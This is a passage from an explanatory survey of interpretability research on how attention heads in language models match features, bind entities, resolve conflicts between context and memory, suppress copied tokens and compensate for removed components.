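Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads trained on artificial data with two hidden properties, where the correct answer was known. It recovered the number of dimensions for each property as long as the head was large enough to hold both. When the head was too small, the properties overlapped in superposition and the counts were wrong. In two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the place in the list usually took two or three dimensions and the word nine or ten. Swapping both sets of coordinates between the keys of two boxes moved most of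 the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had a negligible effect. Researchers can also measure the part of each score that the two properties don't account for, which was not zero. The method's main limitation is that researchers must know what to look for.

Draye and colleagues change the model instead. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. The gate opens with probability sigmoid(q·k), and when it is closed, the attention weight is zero. They then continue training the model, penalizing open gates only while it predicts text about as well as before. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, with only small rises in prediction error. On a text of 64 tokens, a typical head in the trained GPT-2 has fewer than ten open connections.

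The researchers tested whether the extra training that makes GPT-2 sparse also makes it easier to explain. They counted how many attention heads account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after it. Across all the tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. However, the extra training may have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one that predicts equally well, so a circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 is only a hypothesis about how the original model works.

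*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one run of the model and doesn't change it. The method applies singular value decomposition to a head's QK matrix, splitting it into channels that each have one direction for the query and one for the key. Every earlier component can write to every channel, and each pairing of component and channel is a candidate signal. The method removes the most influential signals one at a time until the attention weight on the chosen token drops below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended to that token, and the method traces each one back through earlier heads in the same way.

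Franco and colleagues' method addresses part of the limit that Kamath and colleagues described. It recomputes the softmax after each removal, so a signal counts only if it raises the chosen token's score relative to its competitors. A constant added to every score, like the 5.0 in the table, would not count. An earlier version of the method used the scores before softmax and produced much larger circuits. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, for sentences like the one about Mary and John, the change cut the average circuit from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215.

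Franco and colleagues compared their circuits with those from patching and found a high overlap. Removing some of the signals often had a measurable effect on the model's answers. They also had a language model describe each signal, and checked whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The method can find that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but not what caused the layer to write it.

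### When a head has more than one job

All these methods can describe a head correctly on one task but misleadingly in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows what a head does across ordinary text. The tool lists the passages where the head is most active, shows which tokens attend to which, and runs QK attribution on any pair a researcher selects. It also plots the head's queries, keys and outputs so that researchers can see whether they fall into separate groups.

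One of the heads Luger and colleagues examined was an early one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, known from a study of how the model decides where to break a line. At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break and helps measure the line's width. On ordinary text, it attends from the second piece of a long word to the first when the tokenizer has split the word, as in "interpret" and "ability". It also attends from "776" to "1" in years such as 1776. The three behaviours formed separate groups in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues use such plots only to generate hypotheses, but here the plots matched the attention patterns, and they are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated jobs.

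Even the description of a single job can be wrong for some inputs. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, and individual examples suggested that the head joins the pieces of each one. When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor QK attribution had shown this limit.

An attention head is better suited to unrelated jobs than a neuron is, because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction of the residual stream and information about split words in another. A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it responds to both, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two.

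A narrow test can also make a head's job look more specialized than it is. Another head in the same model was known for finding the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained such a question. Its one broad job seems to be fetching whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess, because they don't have a description precise enough to check against every example.

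For a third head, the tokens themselves were misleading. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that did not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In one passage, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a". QK attribution traced this to features for Zambia, the passage's subject, which an earlier head had copied to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention to "a" was 0.27. This explains the passage, but many of the head's other examples still don't fit the pattern.

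A model's mechanism can change with the prompt. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence of the Mary-and-John type and found that GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied with the wording instead. Averaging over all the sentences may therefore describe a circuit that the model doesn't use on any of them.

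HeadVis examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it can't detect a rule that depends on several candidates. For example, a head could give names higher scores than pronouns, and softmax would then make it attend to a name if there is one and to a pronoun otherwise. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads work this way.

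## How attention heads find the right item in a text

When a sequence of tokens appears in a text for the second time, a language model can often predict how it continues. Suppose token A was followed by token B, and A has just appeared again. An induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. It can find B through K-composition, because a head in an earlier layer has added information about A at B's position. Elhage and colleagues described this pair of heads in small attention-only models in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues studied such pairs in larger models in 2022.

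In the Aunt Sally text, Kamath and colleagues identified the features that each step matches. At "Sally", the earlier heads pair a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." At the second "Aunt", the later heads match the "name of an aunt or uncle" features and also have a general preference for names. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the copying stopped, so the general preference was not enough on its own, even though "Sally" was the only first name in the text.

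Several feature matches can contribute to one attention score. If the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features match each other separately. Both matches add to the score, so a token with both scores higher than a token with only one. Kamath and colleagues did not examine how distance affects these heads, but it should matter when a text contains several names with titles, since each name belongs with the nearest title.

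*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some of a model's many induction heads respond to a short repeated prefix and others to a long one, though they seem to do the same thing. A long match is better evidence of what comes next, since a common word such as "the" may have been followed by dozens of different words earlier in the text.

Induction is the best understood of these mechanisms, but it takes up only a small part of a model's attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in the open model Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Once attention sinks were excluded, induction, copying and structural operations together accounted for about a tenth of the attention, while content words at least 65 tokens back received 18.4%. Induction would presumably have a larger share in texts with more repetition.

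### Matching on sound or meaning

Some induction heads don't need an exact repetition. Luger and colleagues found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works on rhymes. In a poem where an earlier line ended in "dream", the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Like an ordinary induction head, it copied literally, with an OV circuit that turned "the current token is a line break" into "say a line break".

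The loose matching therefore happens entirely in the QK circuit. Other heads in the model match a word with its translation, a word with its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Heads in early layers mostly match exact tokens, and the looser kinds appear in the middle layers. The usual test for induction heads underestimates the looser heads because it counts attention only after exact repetitions.

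The OV circuit can also change the information it passes on. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" ("big"). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads connects the features for "small" to those for "large". When they weakened the "opposite" features in these heads' queries, the model began to predict "petit" ("small") and near-synonyms such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

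### Finding the answer among several options

In a multiple-choice question, the right option may share no words with the question. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens of "1945". Attention heads at the final position had queries that matched this feature, so they attended to those tokens and helped carry the letter B to the final position. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer.

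To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B and added it at option A or C, which changed the model's answer. The heads that fetch the letter therefore depend on other parts of the model to identify the correct option first. Those parts seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the war's end in the question, but the researchers could not trace this step further because their features left too much of the computation unexplained.

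*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also divides answering a multiple-choice question into two stages, deciding on an answer and then binding it to its letter. It builds on 2023 work by Lieberum and colleagues, who found heads that attend from the final token to the correct letter. Those heads may represent a letter by its place in the list, such as "second option".

The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the one that seems to fetch any content the model has marked as relevant, not only answers. Luger and colleagues saw it do so when the model labeled the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue, although different features were active in each case. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. If w₁ and w₂ are two such features,

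w₁ · w₂ ≈ 0, but (W_K w₁) · (W_K w₂) is large

A query that matches one feature will therefore tend to match the other. The head's query matrix brings different features together in the same way. By contrast, in the same analysis of the head that joins the two pieces of a year, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

Other heads, called "filter heads", select items by category. Given a list and a question about the fruits in it, such a head attends to the fruits. Sharma and colleagues described these heads in 2025, and Lee and colleagues later found that, for each of five categories, the matching signal took up only one dimension of the head's query and key space. When they swapped the category coordinates of a fruit and an animal, attention moved from one to the other, but not all of it, so these heads also match on something else.

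### Checking whether two things fit

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that the model has some heads that attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, which they call concordance heads, and others that do so when the two don't fit, which they call discordance heads. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of a banana and compares it with the one in the question.

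A yellow feature in the query and a banana feature in the key raise the score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads. A red feature in the query has the opposite effect. The heads read broadly similar information from "banana" in both cases, so the answer depends mainly on which heads carry that information. Concordance heads turn it into a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", while discordance heads turn it into a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

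On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". In further tests, scaling the output of a single head of either kind could flip the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it, just as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product. But because the two changes were made through different heads, the concordance heads may instead have a weaker effect on the answer per unit of steering.

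The same heads help check sums. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when the 5 is changed to a 6. At "23", a feature for numbers five apart interacts with the feature for 5 or 6. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23.

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to items that don't belong, a pattern that Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. It singled out the foreign city in 98% of their test sentences about a country and five cities, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

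The head's weights show how it picks out the foreign city. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine is −0.47 for those cities and about zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities and barely changes the foreign city's score, so the foreign city gets the most attention after the softmax. If the four local cities scored −2 and the foreign one 0, the foreign city would get 65% of the attention given to the five.

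### Keeping facts attached to the right person

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model needs to know which country goes with which person, and a general preference for countries would not distinguish Thailand from France. Researchers call this the binding problem. The model cannot have learned these pairings in training, so it has to represent them in its activations as it reads.

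Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a matching tag, or binding ID, to the two members of each pair. For pair number k, the activations are approximately

person: f(person) + b(k)

country: g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) depend on which pair they tag, not on who or what is in it. The model finds Bob's country by selecting the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

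The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 texts. In LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, they then swapped only the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's answer for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairing, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

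A tag stays with its item when the item moves. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. They also found that many mixtures of tags work as tags, but the model confused the pairs when the two tags in use were too close together.

The tags also transferred between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, replacing the model's tags with ones estimated from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags estimated from the same task. Tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, tags from longer biographies gave 47%, and random vectors gave 31%. Every sufficiently large model that the researchers tested in two families used binding IDs, but the researchers found a different mechanism on one question-answering task.

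### When order and content point to different items

These tests used only two or three pairs, so knowing whether an item belonged to the first, second or third pair was enough to find its partner. Later studies described this as a positional mechanism, in which the model works out the pair's number and retrieves the other member. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine the positional mechanism with two other signals.

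One of their examples has four pairs. Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers run the model on the second text, copy the residual stream at the last position just before retrieval, and put it into the run on the first text. The model's answer then shows which signal it relied on:

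- "Jam" means that it used the order, because Ann's pair comes second in the second text.
- "Ale" means that it used the name "Ann", which they call the lexical signal.
- "Pie" means that it used a direct pointer to the answer, which they call the reflexive signal.

The model needs a pointer when the answer comes before the word used to look it up. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is who loves tea, the causal mask keeps information about "tea" from reaching the earlier position of "Tim", so the key at that position can't match a query for "tea". The model must first retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to find the name.

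A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would give the same result in this test. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text did not mention. Copying the stream at the same layer no longer produced the second text's answer, as expected if the stream held a pointer to a word missing from the first text. Copying it one layer later produced "cod", so by then the stream held the answer itself.

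In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the positional signal almost entirely determined the choice for the first and last groups in a list of 20. For groups in the middle, the signal was blurred and often pointed to neighboring groups, and it alone accounted for only about 20% of the model's choices. The other two signals were sharper. With three items per group, the model relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the answer came first in its group, on the lexical signal when it came last, and on both when it came second.

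Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w × N(i; p, σ) + u (if i = l) + v (if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ is greatest around the middle of the list. The weights u and v depend on where l and r fall in the list. After fitting the formula to Gemma-2 2B, the researchers tested it on new combinations of signals by comparing the formula's probabilities with the model's, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

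| Signals in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all groups equal) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Exact position does worse than treating all groups equally because it puts all the probability on one group, often not the one the model favors. The experiment deliberately makes the signals point to different groups, but in ordinary text they all point to the same one, and the more precise signals compensate for the imprecision of the positional signal.

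The signals also affect each other. When the lexical signal points close to the positional signal's group, it gets stronger and the positional signal gets weaker. When it points close to the reflexive signal's group, it gets weaker. The formula leaves out these interactions but still fits well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general mixture of signals in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

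When the researchers lengthened the text by putting filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and order had slightly more influence. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this might help explain why models lose information in the middle of long texts. This cause would be different from the general position bias that the causal mask produces, and both could contribute.

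Order and content can also compete within a single head. In Lee and colleagues' test with boxes, swapping one of these signals between keys moved some attention, but less than swapping both. In one example, the head gave some positional score to one wrong box and some lexical score to another. These errors are easy to miss after softmax.

### How training affects binding

A model that relies only on order can fail when a list is longer than those it trained on. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) examined a text-only model that linked colors to shapes by counting positions. Cutting attention between a color and its shape had no critical effect, and the researchers could not recover an item's color or shape from the activations at its position. The model never represented "red circle" as a unit, and its counting failed at unfamiliar positions.

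More varied training data can favor a mechanism that works with any token. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. After one complete example, the model received two new tokens and had to supply the third. Some heads attended from the example's third token to the earlier token that matched it. These heads' output represented the pattern and changed little when the tokens changed.

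To check that the models used this representation, Li and Webb replaced the average activation for one pattern with the average for the other. When tokens could appear in either role during training, this changed the answer to the other pattern's in 98% of cases. When each token appeared only as A or only as B, the replacement almost never changed the answer. These models still answered nearly all ordinary test questions correctly, apparently because they had learned which tokens went in which role. Some of the same kinds of variety also determined whether binding IDs developed in a separate task. Signs of both mechanisms appeared even in networks made only of MLP layers, so neither depends on attention.

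### When the facts change

A model may also have to revise a pairing. Suppose a text puts a rabbit in box R and a sock in box S, then swaps their contents. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence that the model keeps the original pairings and works out the change when it has to answer, rather than updating its representation of each box as soon as it reads the swap.

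When the question is what box R contains, information about the sock goes directly from its original mention to the last position, while information about the boxes goes through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had already built an updated list, information about the sock should have reached the answer through the new representation of box R. Activation patching also had a stronger effect at the colon just before the answer than at the end of the swap sentence.

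The full Gemma-2 9B model was 100% accurate. Keeping only 38 of its 672 heads and replacing the outputs of the others with their averages gave 89% accuracy. Random sets of 38 heads gave 34%, about as good as guessing among three objects. In the 38-head set that gave 89%, one group of heads identifies which original pairing is now relevant. Its output changes the queries of later heads, which then attend to the right object.

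Oh and Demberg tested this group of heads by copying only its attention weights from another prompt. When the answer in the other prompt was in the first box mentioned, the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. When the other prompt had different objects but the answer was in the same place, the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore help select a place in the text but do not carry the object itself. The Llama models behaved similarly but held the binding information mainly in the keys, while the Gemma models held it in both queries and keys.

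### Help from the tokens in between

Even copying a name can depend on other tokens. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short texts that introduced a person and then asked for the person's name. When only 8 to 12 consecutive layers could read the name, the model never recovered it if those layers were among the first 18 of its 36 layers. Two groups of layers in the second half did most of the copying, one around layer 20 and one near the end.

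The researchers then stopped every position except the last from attending to the name. They set the relevant attention weights to zero after softmax, which left the other weights at that step unchanged. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". It could apparently still identify the person but had trouble copying the exact word.

In two of the five kinds of text, the model often gave a wrong name or none at all, and the last position attended much less to the right name in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its earlier level, almost all the answers again identified the right person. Letting the other tokens attend to the name in just two early layers also brought back many of the exact answers. Those tokens mostly did not store the name. A description sometimes held enough information to recover the name,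 but only if the description was accurate and closely associated with the person, as "a physicist" is with Einstein.

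## How a model settles between two conflicting answers

There may be support for more than one answer at the last position in a text. For example, a prompt can state that Google developed the iPhone, while the model's weights favor "Apple". Each attention head and MLP layer adds a positive or negative amount to the logit of each name, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

Suppose the components that recall who developed the iPhone bring "Apple" to a logit of 3, and the heads that copy from the prompt bring "Google" to 4 (these numbers are invented). If these are the only candidates, "Google" gets 73% of the probability. If another head lowers the logit for "Google" by 2, the probability of "Google" falls to 27%. "Apple" becomes the more likely answer, although the head added nothing to its logit and needs no information about who developed the iPhone.

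As with attention weights, the odds between the two names depend only on the gap between their logits, so adding 2 to "Apple" would have shifted the odds just as much as subtracting 2 from "Google". But the two changes affect other tokens differently. A third candidate, "the", with a logit of 2 would start with 9% of the probability. Subtracting 2 from "Google" would raise that to 21%, while adding 2 to "Apple" would reduce it to 4%. If an intervention makes a model give more unrelated answers, it may have suppressed one candidate without strengthening the other.

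When two answers have nearly equal support, a weak contribution can decide between them. Researchers at Anthropic saw a possible case in 2025, in a model they had trained to recommend chocolate in recipes even where it was inappropriate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for that answer came from features for recipes in general, and only a little came from features for the biases that its training had rewarded. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". But steering can push a feature below zero, so removing the weak contribution alone might not have changed the answer.

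### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this kind of conflict with capital cities. Their prompts stated a wrong capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They paired every country with every wrong capital to make 62,992 prompts, and ran them on GPT-2 and on the Pythia models, whose training text is public.

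The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital. They copied a false capital more readily when it was a rarely mentioned city such as Palikir than when it was an often-mentioned one such as Beijing. Larger models gave the real capital more often, and this increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most often.

Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that consistently raised one answer over the other. They found one such "memory head" among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers naming the false capital from 26% to 86% and cut the share naming the real one from 43% to 4%. Because the negative multiplier reverses the head's usual effect, the experiment shows how far one head can move the answer but doesn't measure how much it normally contributes.

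Moving the answer the other way was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of real capitals only to 50%, perhaps because MLP layers supply much of a remembered fact. The head also promoted geographical words in general. With the same multipliers on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts, the model gave both true and false answers less often and invalid ones more often. The head seems to supply geographical information rather than promote true answers in general.

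*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts from CounterFact. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the false answer 96% of the time. Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, gave the true answer in about 30% of cases.

In GPT-2, the logits of both answers at the last position rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The false answer's logit began to exceed the other's after the fifth layer, and attention layers contributed more to this gap than MLP layers did. Competition between two answers can continue until late in the network, whereas models often resolve an ambiguous word in their middle layers.

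Several heads in the later layers raised the false answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), accounted for about 70% of all the contributions against it. When Ortu and colleagues removed both, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

These two heads attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, rather than to "iPhone", where one might expect them to retrieve "Apple". Each subtracted more than 1 from the logit of "Google", the largest reductions by any head in the model, and their contributions to "Apple" were below the average for their layers. They therefore helped the true answer by suppressing its competitor. Ortu and colleagues suggest that this may be easier to learn than promoting the fact. To lower the token it attends to, a head needs only that token's identity, which is available at the token's position,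 whereas a head that promotes "Apple" has to retrieve the fact.

Strengthening the heads had a much larger effect than removing them. Multiplying their attention weights on the false answer by 5 raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

### How a head suppresses a copied word

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already studied attention head L10H7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary text, and found that it mainly lowers the logits of words that earlier components predict will be repeated. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

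Earlier components predict "love" because the word is already in the text. The residual stream at "and" then points partly in the direction that raises the logit of "love". The head's QK circuit matches this prediction to the earlier token "love" and attends to it. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, so "war" can become the top prediction instead of "love".

If α is the head's attention weight on "love" and c measures how strongly its OV circuit suppresses that word, the contribution is roughly

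change in logit("love") = −α × c

The attention weight α tends to be larger when the earlier prediction of "love" is stronger. With a made-up value of 4 for c, an α of 0.5 subtracts 2 from the logit, as in the Google example. If no earlier component predicts "love", the head usually attends to it only weakly and subtracts almost nothing.

McDougall and colleagues checked both circuits across GPT-2's vocabulary. For each token, they built a query from the prediction of that token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token's own key. Queries built from a token's input vector matched much less well, so the head responds to what the model is about to output, not simply to earlier copies of the current word. On the output side, for 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended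 to it.

To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except these two operations. The two operations alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on GPT-2's predictions in ordinary text. This is an unusually complete account of one head, but it doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Suppressing copies makes the model less overconfident. L10H7 reduced GPT-2's overconfidence, while most other heads increased it. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether the head formed for that reason or to correct the crude copying of earlier heads. They found weaker signs of copy suppression in other GPT-2 and Pythia models. Claude 3.5 Haiku has late-layer features that look similar. One is active where "Austin" is likely to come next and lowers that token's logit. Anthropic's researchers suspect that such features regulate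 confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

On the iPhone prompt, L10H7 suppresses "Google" only because the word appears in the prompt and earlier heads promote repeating it. By this account, the head would also suppress "Apple" if the prompt had said that instead.

### What held up in later tests

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) put true statements in the prompts to test whether the heads suppress only falsehoods. The models nearly always repeated the true answer, but when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to it by 10, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B gave it less than 70% of the time. Pythia's other answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also". The heads therefore suppress copying whether the statement is true or false.

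The original experiment also had a flaw that made recall look stronger than it was. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts but only 23% on the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false one. When GPT-2 stopped copying the false answer, it may often have copied the true one from the subject's name instead of recalling it. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Strengthening the heads still raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40% when the subject's name didn't contain the answer.

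When Campregher and colleagues changed the opening word and the structure of the sentences, strengthening the same two GPT-2 heads still produced more true answers. Strengthening random heads in the same layers by a moderate amount had little effect.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also found that GPT-2's top prediction was right for only 5,179 of the original study's 10,000 prompts, although the study had meant to use only facts the model could already complete. After filtering the prompts again, they reproduced the finding that a few attention heads play a decisive role in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

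Dotsinski and colleagues then replaced the repeated sentence with a question. After stating that Google developed the iPhone, the prompt now asked which company developed it. The facts and false statements were of the same kind as before, but GPT-2 no longer had an unfinished copy of the earlier sentence to complete. The shares below are calculated from the researchers' counts. Almost no other answers appear in the results from before the heads were strengthened, because the researchers had filtered them out.

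| Prompt ending | Attention of the two heads | True answer | False answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by 5 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question | Normal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question | Multiplied by 5 | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Changing the wording helped the true answer about as much as strengthening the heads did. Doing both nearly eliminated the false answer, but much of its share went to unrelated words. This is expected when heads lower one candidate without raising the other.

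The subject made a larger difference than the opening word. GPT-2 gave the true answer 1.9% of the time with "Review" in place of "Redefine", and 6.4% with "Assess". Strengthening the two heads made the true answer more common than the false one for cars, computers and telecommunications, where product names often contain the company's name. In the other domains, the false answer remained more common.

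In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no small group of heads with a comparable effect. The interventions they tried, such as switching off the main copying head or strengthening the two heads that most favored the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The selection between answers may be spread over more heads. The method may also have missed important heads, since it ranks them by their direct contributions to the logits.

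Campregher and colleagues found that some attention heads in Pythia-6.9B affected only certain kinds of answers. One head favored the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution across all prompts was close to zero, so researchers looking only at that average would have overlooked it.

An attention head's role may not be fixed, even on one kind of question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads that favored the context and heads that favored memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore an unreliable way to control whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory.

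The link between a fact's popularity and the outcome has held up better than the role of particular heads. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models, including a Llama and a Gemini model, in cases where the text competed with the model's own answer, for example because the model had already committed to its answer. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the text by 31 to 40%. The Llama model followed the text 85% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 54% of the time for those it was most certain of.

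*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradicting texts were less persuasive for facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these traits predicted the outcome more consistently than popularity did. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied on memory more often when the text was less plausible. These studies measured the models' answers, so they don't show which components produced the differences.

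A model's training text can also contain contradictory claims, which leaves the model with two stored answers and nothing in the prompt to decide between them. According to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), very few studies have examined how models handle such conflicts.

### Why removing a component can understate its role

On any single run, the contributions to a logit add up exactly, apart from normalization. It would be natural to expect that removing a head that adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit lowers that logit by 0.5. Often it falls by less, because later components respond to the change. Researchers call this self-repair, and measure it as

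self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the effect of removal would credit the head with less than half of what it contributes in the intact model.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

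Copy suppression produces some of this compensation. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of a name and a later suppression head responds by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 1. Removing the first head also stops the suppression, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 3. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, McDougall and colleagues removed the three GPT-2 heads that do most to copy the right name. The two suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed.

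Backup heads accounted for much of the rest. They copy names too, but they attend less to a name when an earlier head has already copied it. After the researchers removed the earlier heads, the backup heads attended more to the name and copied it.

The two suppression heads can also compensate for each other. L11H10 has less to suppress once L10H7 has lowered a word's logit, so removing only L10H7 leaves a stronger prediction, which L11H10 then suppresses more. Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, which prevents this compensation and better measures their combined effect.

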